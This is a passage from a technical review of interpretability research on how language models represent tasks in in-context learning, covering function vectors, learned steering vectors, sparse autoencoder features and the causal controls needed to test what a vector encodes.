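| 0.6 billion | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
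| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

Both parts are present at every size, so the model does not switch from one to the other. In the smallest model they are about equal and cancel when the labels are exchanged. As the models grow, $R$ increases faster than $P$. This difference could produce the effect of size that Wei and colleagues observed, even if the larger models have no new mechanism.

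The two parts use partly different components. In Qwen3-4B, removing the MLPs outside the circuit reduced performance by 3.8 nats with natural labels and by 1.1 nats with arbitrary ones. With natural labels, the model also used 110 more heads that barely mattered when the labels were "foo" and "bar". Some of the recognition heads that Yang, Cho and Inoue removed may be of this kind, which would explain why they mattered less when the labels were numbers. It is unknown whether $P$ depends on function vector heads, because Gao and Gao did not identify those heads in their models.

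Kim (2025), in *Task Schema and Binding*, also found that a prompt can carry the kind of answer and the particular pairing separately. Kim patched late MLP outputs from a prompt that paired names with foods into one that paired names with sports, and the predictions shifted towards foods in every trial. Kim also patched a late residual-stream state from a prompt that paired Tim with basketball into one that paired him with tennis, and the model answered "basketball" in 62% of cases. The two rates are not directly comparable, because a shift towards foods is easier to achieve than one exact word.

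Labels in the prompt can also displace the natural answer when they have no consistent relation to the inputs. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, labelled descriptions of animals with five nonsense words in random order. Four models put 42–67% of their probability on those five words and less than 0.2% on "dog", the sensible answer. Liu takes this as evidence against the view that models infer a task by Bayesian reasoning. But a Bayesian model could make the same prediction, because eight nonsense labels in a row are good evidence that the next label will be nonsense too.

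Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found evidence that task recognition and task learning compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition is associated with worse in-context learning. Combining two small models with adaptive weighting let them outperform a single model more than twice their size.

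## How later layers turn the vector into an answer

Adding a function vector in the early-middle layers can make the model perform the task, but adding it in late layers has almost no effect. The drop is sharpest in the largest models, even though function vectors are most effective in those models when added at the best layer. Todd and colleagues infer that the vector triggers nonlinear computations in later layers rather than producing the answer itself.

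Additions to the residual stream persist, so a function vector reaches the unembedding matrix whether it is added after layer 9 or layer 27. If it worked by directly raising the scores of certain words, the choice of layer wouldn't matter. Adding the vector, unlike overwriting a late state, deletes nothing about the query, so its failure at late layers must have to do with the layers it has skipped.

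Those layers need not be nonlinear, though. Suppose the layers after layer $l$ multiply the added vector $v$ by a matrix $M_l$, so that the final state changes by $M_l v$. After the last layer, $M_l$ is the identity because no layers remain. If $M_9 v$ points towards the answer words and $v$ does not, the vector will work when added at layer 9 and fail when added after the last layer, even though every step is linear. The late-layer failure therefore rules out a vector that acts directly on the output, but not one that later layers transform linearly.

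### Training a vector instead of extracting one

To study this transformation, Yang obtained vectors by training them. The method adds a vector $\theta$ to the residual stream of a zero-shot prompt and adjusts it by gradient descent to minimise

$$-\log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

where $x$ is the query and $y$ the correct answer. The model's weights stay fixed. Each layer and position gets its own vector, with 4,096 numbers in Llama-3.1-8B. For antonyms, the researchers used 240 labelled examples for training and 160 to decide when to stop.

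The experiments covered seven datasets: antonyms, capital cities, first letters and four kinds of sentence classification. The table gives average accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. With eight demonstrations and no vector, the model scored just under 80%.

| Where the vectors were added | Hidden-state vector | Function vector | Learned vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final token, layer 16 | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
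| Fourth token, layer 16 | 2.2% | 2.7% | 78.4% |
| Last five tokens, layer 16 | 18.0% | 31.9% | 86.4% |
| Final token, every fourth layer | 19.2% | 6.1% | 82.4% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18.2% | 0.4% | 51.4% |
| Final token of a few-shot prompt, layer 16 | 56.1% | 74.8% | 84.6% |

Layer 16 is later than the best layer for most function vectors, so the first row slightly understates how well they can perform. But the learned vectors did better at every layer. They also still had some effect when the researchers trained and added them in late layers, although accuracy declined with depth. Yang takes this as evidence that there is no depth beyond which a model can no longer use a task vector.

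Some of the gain comes from getting the model to answer with one of the task's labels. SNLI is a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. When the researchers added its vector to prompts from the sentiment dataset SST-2, accuracy was 0%. Guessing between the two sentiment labels would give about 50%, so the model must have been answering with other words. With the same vector, accuracy was 46% on RTE, which is also about whether one sentence follows from another and, in these experiments, has the same two labels as SNLI, "true" and "false". That is no better than guessing, so the vector seems to have transferred little besides the labels.

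### The heads that read the vector

A vector added at the final token can affect an attention head there because the head also attends to its own position. If $\alpha$ is the attention it pays to the final token, the vector changes its output by roughly

$$\alpha\, W_O W_V\, \theta$$

where $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the head's value and output matrices. This is linear in $\theta$, apart from normalisation and any change in the attention weights.

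Yang calculated $W_O W_V \theta$ for every head after the injection layer, added up the results, rescaled the sum to the length of $\theta$ and inserted it in place of $\theta$. In Llama-3.1-8B this restored much of the gain in accuracy. It also worked in four of the other seven models, but not in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B. Even where the method succeeds, the evidence is indirect, because the sum does not account for how strongly each head attends to the final token, and the later layers then process it again. A success shows that the sum is itself a usable task vector, but does not directly show that the original vector affected the answer through these heads in the same way.

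A similar reconstruction from MLP outputs recovered much less, and adding it to the reconstruction from heads brought no improvement. The researchers conclude that the heads matter more. However, they fed each MLP $\theta$ alone, whereas in the model an MLP receives $\theta$ together with everything else at that position. An MLP that combines "give the opposite" with "clean" would contribute nothing useful in this test.

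The ablations were more consistent. The researchers scored each later head by multiplying the size of its output by the sensitivity of the right answer's probability to that output. In all eight models, zeroing the top 10% of these heads reduced accuracy far more than zeroing random heads. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 10% is about 50 heads. Most of them come soon after the injection layer, with a second, smaller group near the end of the model. The top heads attend more to the last few tokens than random heads do.

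The random heads are a weak comparison, because they attend mostly to the first token and often do very little. The selected heads might also include some that carry the query and would matter with or without a task vector. The result shows that the answer depends on the selected heads, but it doesn't separate those that read the vector from those that carry the query.

### Rotation in early layers, scaling in late ones

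Yang next tested whether one matrix could describe everything that happens to the vector between its insertion and the final state. On SST-2, the researchers added slightly different noisy copies of $\theta$ to many prompts and fitted a matrix $W$ such that

$$W\theta \approx h'_L - h_L$$

where $h'_L$ and $h_L$ are the final states with and without the vector. To check the fit, they used $W$ to construct a new vector. If $u_{\text{pos}}$ and $u_{\text{neg}}$ are the unembedding vectors of "positive" and "negative", then $W^\top(u_{\text{pos}} + u_{\text{neg}})$ is the direction that should raise the two labels' combined score the most. Rescaled and inserted at the same layer, this vector matched the accuracy of the learned one at most layers.

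Any such matrix can be written as $W = Q\Sigma$, where $\Sigma$ stretches a vector along certain perpendicular directions and $Q$ rotates it. Applying only the rotation to vectors from early layers turned them towards the unembedding vectors of the labels. Multiplying an early vector by the unembedding matrix gave unrelated words before the rotation and words connected with the task afterwards. The matrix $W$ barely rotated vectors from late layers and mainly changed their length.

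Part of this trend is unavoidable, because the fewer layers remain, the less they can rotate a vector, and after the last layer $W$ is the identity. The informative finding is that vectors from early layers rotate a long way and end up pointing at the labels.

The layer-by-layer measurements are consistent with this explanation. A vector added at layer 8 took several layers to visibly affect the label scores, while one added at layer 24 changed them immediately. The effect went from delayed to immediate between layers 18 and 20. In ordinary few-shot prompts, the state at the final token also starts to favour the label words at about that depth.

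A learned vector can work in a late layer where a function vector fails, because training finds a separate vector for each layer and can find one for a late layer that already points at the labels. A function vector is the same wherever a researcher adds it, and after a late layer too few layers remain to turn it towards the answer.

### Linear in the vector but not in the query

Todd and colleagues' claim of nonlinear computation and Yang's nearly linear map sound incompatible, but they concern different things. Take a toy model in which $x = 1$ stands for "clean" and $x = -1$ for "dirty", and $v$ is 1 if the antonym vector is present and 0 if not. Let the later layers compute

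$$y = x(1 - 2v) = x - 2xv$$

The model repeats the query word without the vector and gives its opposite with it. For either query, the output changes in proportion to $v$, so the computation is linear in the vector. Adding the vector changes the output by −2 for "clean" and +2 for "dirty". The computation as a whole is nonlinear because it multiplies the vector by the query. A single linear map from vector to output, fitted to both queries, would predict the average change, which is zero.

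SST-2 doesn't require such a product. The same vector can raise the scores of both "positive" and "negative" for every review, and the model can then use the review to select between them. The vector built from $W$ was designed to raise both labels, and it still produced the right answers. Yang fitted the map only on SST-2, so the result doesn't contradict the claim that antonyms need nonlinear processing. Fitting one map to antonym prompts, and then a separate map for each query word, would show how much of the later computation depends on the query.

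### Features that detect a task and features that execute it

Kharlapenko and colleagues studied units smaller than whole vectors, the features of their sparse autoencoders. Only a few features are active on any one token, and researchers interpret each feature by reading the text on which it is most active.

In Gemma 1 2B, which has 18 layers, they found two families of features that matter for few-shot tasks. Execution features, which they studied at layer 12, are active just before the model has to carry out a task. In ordinary text such as "hot and cold", the antonym feature is active on "and". Detection features, at layer 11, are active where a task has just been completed, as on "cold". The split is clear in few-shot prompts, where the table shows the share of each family's total activation by type of token:

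| Token | Detection features | Execution features |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 96.8% | 6.5% |
| Arrow | 0.0% | 89.8% |
| Input | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Newline | 0.0% | 0.5% |

Adding a single execution feature to a zero-shot prompt made the right answer more likely, usually for just one task or a few related ones. Tasks that involved translating into English shared a general translation feature and needed another feature for the language.

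To test the link between detection and execution features, the researchers removed the strongest detection feature for each task and measured the matching execution feature. The execution feature became much weaker for most tasks, except naming a person's profession and forming the gerund. The researchers held the attention weights fixed, so the test covers only the information that heads and MLPs pass on, and not any influence of the detection features on which positions the heads attend to.

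The researchers also mapped a wider circuit, using gradients to estimate the indirect effect of each feature at each type of token. They then kept only the most important features in layers 10 to 17 and set the others to zero. The score for a circuit $C$ was

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m$ measures performance, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with all these features removed. A circuit of 500 nodes, each a feature at one type of token, reached an average of 0.6. When they removed features only in layers 11 and 12, keeping 10 to 60 nodes was enough for the same score. The task information thus seems to pass through a fairly small set of features in the middle of the model, while turning it into an answer involves many more.

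Each circuit was also specific to its task. When the researchers removed enough of one task's most important nodes to lower its score to 0.3, most other tasks were largely unaffected, except closely related ones, such as other translation tasks.

The name "execution feature" is slightly too strong. The feature for the antonym task is active before the answer and makes it more likely, but it is the same for "clean" and "early", so it can't contain "dirty" or "late". In effect, it signals that an antonym is needed, and later components still have to combine it with the query to find the right word.

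### Comparing the vector with the few-shot distribution

Accuracy says little about whether a vector has the same effect as demonstrations. Kwon and colleagues therefore propose to compare the whole distribution of predictions. Their measure is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$d = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(P_{\text{few-shot}} \,\|\, P_{\text{vector}})\big]$$

over the task's labels, and a value of 0 means that the two distributions are identical. Suppose the model gives the right label a probability of 0.70 with demonstrations. A vector that yields 0.68 has a divergence of about 0.001, and one that yields 0.99 has a divergence of about 0.78. Both give the right answer, but only the first reproduces the effect of the demonstrations.

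The researchers varied the demonstrations and tested four existing methods on four datasets in two models. Accuracy tended to be higher when divergence was lower, and most correlations exceeded 0.6 in magnitude. Computing $d$ does not require the correct answers to the test queries.

They then designed a method to reduce $d$. It acts on the final layer's state $h(x)$ for a bare query and predicts how demonstrations would have changed it. The prediction is $v = Wh(x)$, where $W$ comes from a formula instead of gradient descent. The researchers run the model on 256 unlabelled queries with and without demonstrations, put the bare-query states in the columns of $H$ and the differences in the columns of $Y$, and compute

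$$W = YH^\top(HH^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The constant $\lambda$ keeps the entries of $W$ from growing too large. These are the average accuracies on eight classification datasets:

| Model | Bare query | Best earlier method | Linear map | 30 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.4% | 68.3% | 71.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama-2-13B | 59.2% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 70.8% | 75.5% | 82.7% |
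| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2% | 69.8% | 77.6% | 84.7% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 69.7% | 76.0% | 79.6% | 85.8% |

The paper's headline gain of 9.2% is in percentage points and applies only to Llama-2-13B. The average gain over the five models is 5.7 points. I2CL, one of the earlier methods, did better than the linear map on both Llama 2 models after the researchers tuned it with labelled examples, as its designers intended.

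The map's output depends on the query, so $v$ is not a task vector in the sense of a $\theta$ that stays the same for every input. If anything plays that role, it is the matrix $W$, which has nearly 17 million entries in Llama-3.1-8B. Kwon and colleagues also tried a constant vector, the average difference between the states with and without demonstrations. In Llama-3.1-8B, this vector scored 55.7%, below the score for a bare query. In the same comparison, the linear map scored 75.2% and a small neural network scored 77.7%.

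This result complements the failure of function vectors in late layers. By the final layer, the model has combined the task with the query, and the demonstrations affect each query differently. Adding a constant vector there can only favour some labels over others by the same amount for every query. Learned vectors can still improve results in late layers because Yang let the model answer with any word, so favouring the labels as a group helps. Kwon and colleagues removed this advantage by allowing only the labels as answers.

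### Success without resemblance

A trained vector can work without resembling anything the model computes on its own. Yang's method trains the vector to produce right answers, without using activations from a few-shot prompt. On SST-2, a vector added at layer 0 reached 92.9%, slightly more than LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method, with half as many trained parameters. When the model processes a few-shot prompt, attention has had at most one layer by that point to bring task information to the final token, so the learned vector is very unlikely to be a copy of something the model normally keeps there.

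Yang argues that learned vectors capture the essence of in-context learning, because they move the model's later states towards those of few-shot prompts. Yang supports this with measures such as the gap between the right and wrong labels' scores and the alignment of the state with the label words. Almost any vector that produced the right labels would improve these measures, regardless of how it did so.

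A close match between output distributions would be stronger evidence, but it doesn't establish a shared mechanism either. Kwon and colleagues fitted a version of their map to the predictions of Qwen-2.5-72B and applied it to the 7-billion-parameter model. The small model's accuracy rose from 73.6% to 80.0%, matching the large model's accuracy with its own map. But the small model's accuracy fell by 13 points on TREC, a dataset of question types where the large model does worse than the small one when both are given demonstrations. The map transferred the large model's behaviour, including its weaknesses, so its success reveals little about how the small model represents the task.

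There is stronger evidence that the model normally uses execution features than that it uses learned vectors. Although the researchers selected these features partly by training, the features are active at the arrows in unaltered few-shot prompts. A comparable test for a learned vector would be to remove its direction from the final token's state in an ordinary few-shot prompt. If the model uses that direction, accuracy should fall more than it does after removing a random direction.

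## What the vector encodes: task, output words or prompt format

A vector that makes a model answer "Paris" for "France" may encode the task "give the capital city", only "name a city", or just the format of a prompt with a one-word answer. Accuracy rises in all three cases, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show which one the vector encodes.

### Translating a vector into words

Todd and colleagues put GPT-J's function vectors through the model's final decoding step, much as Hendel and colleagues did with hidden states. The most probable tokens were:

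| Task | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong, negate, destroy |
| Capital city | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris, London, Madrid |
| Past tense | received, changed, killed, answered, Changed |
| Plural | cards, stocks, helmets, items, phones |
| Capital letter | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter, Actor, Container |
| French | fragments such as "masc" and "embr" |

Most of the lists consist of possible answers. The antonym list is closer to a description of the task, and the French list is nonsense.

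If these words were all that mattered, any vector that decodes to the same words should work equally well. To test this, the researchers kept only the $k$ most probable tokens for a task $t$ and trained a new vector to match their probabilities:

$$\hat v_{tk} = \arg\min_v \; \text{CE}\big(Q_{tk}, D(v)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the decoding step, $Q_{tk}$ is the distribution over the top $k$ tokens, and CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the two distributions match. The new vectors matched almost perfectly, but their accuracy on bare queries was usually much lower:

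| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all 50,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capital letter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Capital city | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Plural | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The top 100 words are therefore not enough for most tasks. Capital cities are the exception, probably because "name a city" nearly determines the answer once the model has processed the country's name.

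The last column is weaker evidence about words than it looks. A function vector in GPT-J has 4,096 entries, so the 50,000 probabilities decoded from it nearly determine its direction. Any vector that matches them all will resemble the original, whether or not the task has anything to do with words. The decoding step also rescales its input, so the probabilities do not determine the vector's length, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

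Vectors from newer models can be much harder to read. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, vectors for the past tense, plurals and Spanish were over 90% accurate but decoded to tokens such as "deo", "aber" and "oman". Depending on the model, only 0.3% to 3.5% of the top 50 tokens matched a correct answer. This count is strict because it excludes plural nouns that aren't in the task's list of answers, but the tokens still look random.

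The paper concludes that the vectors encode instructions for a computation instead of answers. This may be right, but unreadable tokens are poor evidence for it. The vectors worked best in fairly early layers, and Yang's learned vectors from early layers also decoded to unrelated words until a rotation turned them towards the task's labels. The paper repeated the test with a corrected decoder, but the correction only scales and shifts each entry separately, so it can't undo a general rotation.

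The same paper reports that a vector can steer a model to an answer that can't be decoded from any layer's state. For capital cities in Llama-3.1-8B, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the right answer was among the ten most probable decoded tokens at most 5.6% of the time without the vector and 7.8% with it. But decoding the last layer's state just gives the model's own next-token prediction, so an answer the model is about to produce should appear there. The gap probably comes from the scoring, because steering got credit for a right answer anywhere in the next five tokens and decoding only for the next one.

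### The same concept in three formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson tested whether the vector for a concept stays the same when the prompt format changes. The seven concepts were antonyms, synonyms, categories ("apple" → "fruit"), causes ("rain" → "wet"), translation, the past tense and plurals. Each appeared in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs involving French or Spanish, and English multiple-choice questions with four lettered options. They tested Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Qwen 2.5 (7 and 72 billion), using 50 prompts for each of the 21 combinations of concept and format.

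The researchers built a function vector for every prompt from the heads with the highest average indirect effect across all the formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, vectors from the same type of question had a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 across all the concepts. Vectors for the same concept were nearly perpendicular when one came from word pairs and the other from multiple-choice questions. The researchers conclude that a function vector encodes something like "antonym in multiple-choice format". Cheng and Zhang interpret activations as output templates, which would make the format matter even more than the concept.

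Nearly perpendicular vectors can still share a concept, though. Suppose that each vector is the sum of a format part $f$ of length 3 and a concept part $c$ of length 1, and that all the parts are perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarities are then

$$\cos(f_1 + c_1,\; f_1 + c_2) = \frac{9}{10}, \qquad \cos(f_1 + c_1,\; f_2 + c_1) = \frac{1}{10}$$

As in the experiment, the vectors for two concepts in one format look almost identical, and the vectors for one concept look almost unrelated across two formats, even though their concept part is exactly the same. Subtracting each format's average vector before comparing would reveal such a part.

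The patching results suggest that there is one. Patching a single head from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted prompts with English word pairs raised the probability of the right word by up to 0.23. Patching from French word pairs raised it by up to 0.41. When the researchers patched from English word pairs into multiple-choice prompts, the largest effect was only 0.02. This may be because the multiple-choice answer is a letter, and even if the model knows that the task is antonyms, it has to compare the options to find the right letter. The need to output a letter can't explain the whole effect of format, because the vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word.

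Changing the format can also make the task harder or easier. Yanaka and Yamamoto asked GPT-J to mark which words in a sentence a "not" applies to. With ten demonstrations, it was right 57% of the time when it had to copy out those words, 25% when it had to give only the last of them, and never when it had to label every word 0 or 1. All three formats require the same judgement about negation, but the model evidently needs other abilities to express it.

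Smaller changes in format matter less. *Steerable but Not Decodable* moved vectors between eight wordings of each task, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". In Llama-3.1-8B, antonym vectors scored 74% on both their own wording and the others. But every wording named the task, so a vector could succeed by getting the model to follow the prompt, without encoding the antonym relation.

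### Concept vectors

Opiełka and colleagues also looked for heads whose output depends on the concept and not on the format. For each head, they computed the cosine similarity between its outputs on every pair of the 1,050 prompts. They then used representational similarity analysis, which here means measuring how well the ranking of these similarities agreed with a table that contained 1 for pairs with the same concept and 0 for all others. A head scores highly if, for example, its outputs on antonym prompts resemble one another in every format. They call the sum of the highest-scoring heads' outputs a concept vector.

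Few heads rank highly on both measures. The table shows how many heads appear in both rankings. The last column is a calculation of how many two random lists of 100 would share:

| Model | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 20 | Shared in top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
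| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The strongest heads for the two properties are clearly different. The longer lists share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, so the properties are not entirely separate.

Concept vectors do vary less with format, but the selection method makes that almost inevitable. Steering is a more independent test. The researchers wrote ambiguous prompts with three pairs for one concept, two pairs that translate English into French, and a query. Without a vector, the models tended to translate. After "salty", Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to "sa", the start of the French "salé", and 2% to "sweet". The next table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector:

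| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French word pairs | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" begin "sucré" and "doux", two French words for "sweet". The function vector from French prompts therefore encoded both the antonym relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly made the model output an opening bracket, as the answers in those prompts do. The concept vector promoted the English antonym every time. "Salty" is a favourable example, since the researchers had chosen the strength of the vectors and the number of heads using antonym prompts. However, concept vectors were also more consistent across the other concepts.

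In a Spanish version of the test, concept vectors from English antonym prompts steered the model to Spanish antonyms, so the vectors must encode something more general than a set of English words.

Concept vectors usually had smaller effects than function vectors from a matching format, and they did almost nothing for bare queries. The ambiguous prompt already contains three examples of the concept, so the vector may only strengthen a task the model has partly inferred. When the researchers patched single heads between formats, they also never found a concept-vector head among the five most effective. The most abstract encoding they found therefore does not have the largest effect on few-shot answers, though the search could have missed heads that work only in combination.

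### Instructions instead of examples

A prompt can also state the task as an instruction. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, extracted function vectors from instructions such as "Reverse the semantic meaning". An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so their corrupted prompts used sampled tokens, text from Wikipedia, or instructions for other tasks, with about the same length and probability as the real instruction. They patched each head's average output under the right instruction into these prompts and kept the 20 heads with the largest effects.

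The resulting vectors raised accuracy on bare queries from under 20% to over 50% in the best models, on a set of about 50 tasks. But the heads selected using instructions were mostly different from those selected using demonstrations. The two sets of 20 shared seven heads in the Llama-3.2-3B models and four in the Llama-3.1-8B models. Random sets would share less than one on average, so the mechanisms overlap to some extent.

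The corrupted prompts may account for part of the difference. Prompts with shuffled labels still show the format and the kind of answer, so a search that uses them does not select heads that carry only that information. The search with instructions can select those heads because its corrupted prompt is an irrelevant sentence, which shows neither.

Davidson and colleagues also added both vectors at once. This worked better than adding either one alone in all the main models except the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests the vectors carry different information. But in some models, adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both, so some of the benefit comes from a stronger intervention.

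Davidson and colleagues then mixed the two procedures, selecting heads with one kind of prompt and recording their outputs with the other. All the mixtures did worse than the ordinary vectors. Selecting heads with instructions and recording outputs with demonstrations mostly worked better than the reverse, so the heads that matter for instructions seem to play some part in learning from examples too. The researchers acknowledge that they can't rule out a representation common to both kinds of prompt that function vectors miss.

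Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, decoded each attention head's output into words and selected the heads whose words describe the task. For antonyms, these words include "opposite" and "reverse". The output of one head in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct decodes to "cities" when the task is to name capitals and to "companies" when it is to name the makers of products. On average over 17 tasks, 73% of the selected heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or demonstrations.

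The selection rule makes some of this agreement likely because it uses one list of descriptive words for both kinds of prompt. It is also lenient, since a head qualifies if one of its top ten tokens is on the list in at least 10% of the prompts. Patching gives better evidence. The heads' average outputs had similar effects on zero-shot prompts whether they came from instructions or demonstrations, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, had much less effect. Outputs from the correct task restored between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so these heads are only part of the mechanism.

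The two papers are compatible, because the same heads could encode the task for both kinds of prompt even if the model depends most on different heads for each.

A vector that carries a description can also promote the words in that description. When Yang and colleagues amplified the heads for "Python" while the model was writing JavaScript, moderate amplification made it switch to Python 90% of the time. Stronger amplification made it just repeat the word "Python".

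Ambiguous examples can activate attention heads for the wrong task. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model output "America" instead of the manufacturer, "Dodge". North Korea could be the missile's maker or its country, and prompts with this example activated the heads for "country" more strongly and the heads for "producer" more weakly.

### A vector for the wrong task

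An August 2026 experiment on Llama-3.2-3B found that a function vector can encode the wrong task even when the model has inferred the right one. Each task was to move forward by $k$ months, with $k$ from 0 to 11, so for $k = 3$, "March" gives "June". The researchers extracted vectors from prompts that used either all 12 months or only some of them as inputs, always with the same number of demonstrations.

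Every set of vectors passed three common checks. The model could do the tasks from the demonstrations. Vectors extracted from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.98. The vectors also improved accuracy on bare queries, and even the worst set raised it from 0.08 to 0.26.

The researchers then read the wrong answers. Many of the vectors made the model name a month next to the one in the query, whatever $k$ was. To measure this, they calculated a margin, the share of answers that were correct minus the share that were neighbouring months, using only shifts of 2 to 10, where a neighbour is always wrong:

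| Months used as inputs | Different months per prompt | Few-shot accuracy on the hardest shift | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 8.6 | 0.38 | +0.35 |
| Nine | 7.1 | 0.44 | +0.34 |
| January–June | 4.9 | 0.83 | −0.31 |
| July–December | 4.9 | 0.81 | −0.46 |
| January–April | 3.0 | 0.61 | −0.70 |
| September–December | 3.0 | 0.54 | −0.94 |

In the last row, 95% of the answers were neighbouring months. The average accuracy didn't show this because the same month or a neighbouring one is the correct answer for a few of the twelve tasks. Without a vector, the model repeats the month in the query, which is right only for $k = 0$ and gives an accuracy of 1/12, or 0.08. If the vectors for $k = 0$, 1 and 11 always worked and the other nine never did, accuracy would be 3/12, or 0.25, which is almost exactly the improved score.

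With demonstrations, the model applied the right shift even to months that didn't appear in them, so the information about $k$ must have reached the answer in some way that the function vector did not capture. The twelve vectors from each set shared a component that made up 80–95% of them, so $k$ accounted for at most a small part of each vector. The researchers tried 672 combinations of layer and strength, and none gave the faulty vectors a positive margin.

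They blame the low diversity of the demonstrations. With three different months per prompt, "name a neighbouring month" may be the closest familiar task. The table fits this explanation, but the four sets that failed are also the only ones with consecutive months. Testing a set of four months spread over the year would separate the effect of low diversity from the effect of using consecutive months. The experiment covers just one model and one family of tasks. The result applies only to function vectors, because hidden-state task vectors didn't work for most shifts even with all 12 months.

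To fix this, the researchers propose scoring which function a vector performs. Their method would choose the most likely rival task and, on queries where the two tasks have different answers, compare how often the model gives each one. This needs no extra runs because researchers already collect the model's answers when they measure accuracy.

### What a causal test must add

The same check applies to ordinary tasks. A vector that turns "France" into "Paris" and "Japan" into "Tokyo" might encode "give the capital" or "give the largest city". Testing it on "Australia" can distinguish the two, because the capital is Canberra and the largest city is Sydney. Accuracy averaged over all countries would barely show the difference.

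Researchers also need to compare a task's vector with a vector for another task that has the same format and the same kind of output. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* compared function vectors with random vectors of the same length, which gave an accuracy of only 0.5%, so not just any disturbance would have worked. But a random vector carries no information about format or the kind of answer, so a function vector could outperform it without encoding the rule.

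Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, used both kinds of control with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Shan took the difference between the model's states when it had to give the number before 3 and the number after 3, and added it to the state for "give the letter after i". If the difference encodes "before instead of after", the answer should move from "j" towards "h". On a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the instruction itself, the averages over all 16 starting points were:

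| Vector added | Effect |
|---|---|
| Difference for the right operation | 0.55 |
| Difference for a wrong operation, same length | 0.29 |
| Random vector, same length | 0.03 |

Only about half of the effect is evidence of something specific to the operation, because using the wrong operation produces the other half. Compared only with random vectors, almost the whole effect would look specific. These differences change with the starting number, so they aren't task vectors, but the same controls would work for task vectors.

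Shan also fixed the criteria in advance and tested 36 combinations of wording, domain and operation on two separate sets of data. Five combinations met the criteria on the first set and three on the second, but only one met them on both. A researcher who reported the best result from a single set could easily have named a vector after an effect that didn't replicate.

The month experiment illustrates why real vectors make better controls. The researchers set thresholds for chance results in two ways, from random data and from the real vectors with their values of $k$ shuffled. The threshold from random data was about 150 times too low in two tests and 100 times too high in another, compared with the threshold from shuffled vectors.

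Even a vector that passes these tests may not be the one the model normally uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) distinguishes the claim that a feature has a particular meaning from the claim that the unmodified model computes with it. To support the first claim, the feature must separate new examples from closely related ones. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can act through a normally dormant pathway even when the patch covers several directions instead of one.

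As with a learned vector, a researcher would also have to remove this vector from the model's activations on ordinary few-shot prompts before calling it the model's own encoding of antonyms. If it is that encoding, the model should stop giving antonyms but still give synonyms in the same format. If synonyms fail as well, the vector probably carries something both tasks need, such as the instruction to answer with a single related word.
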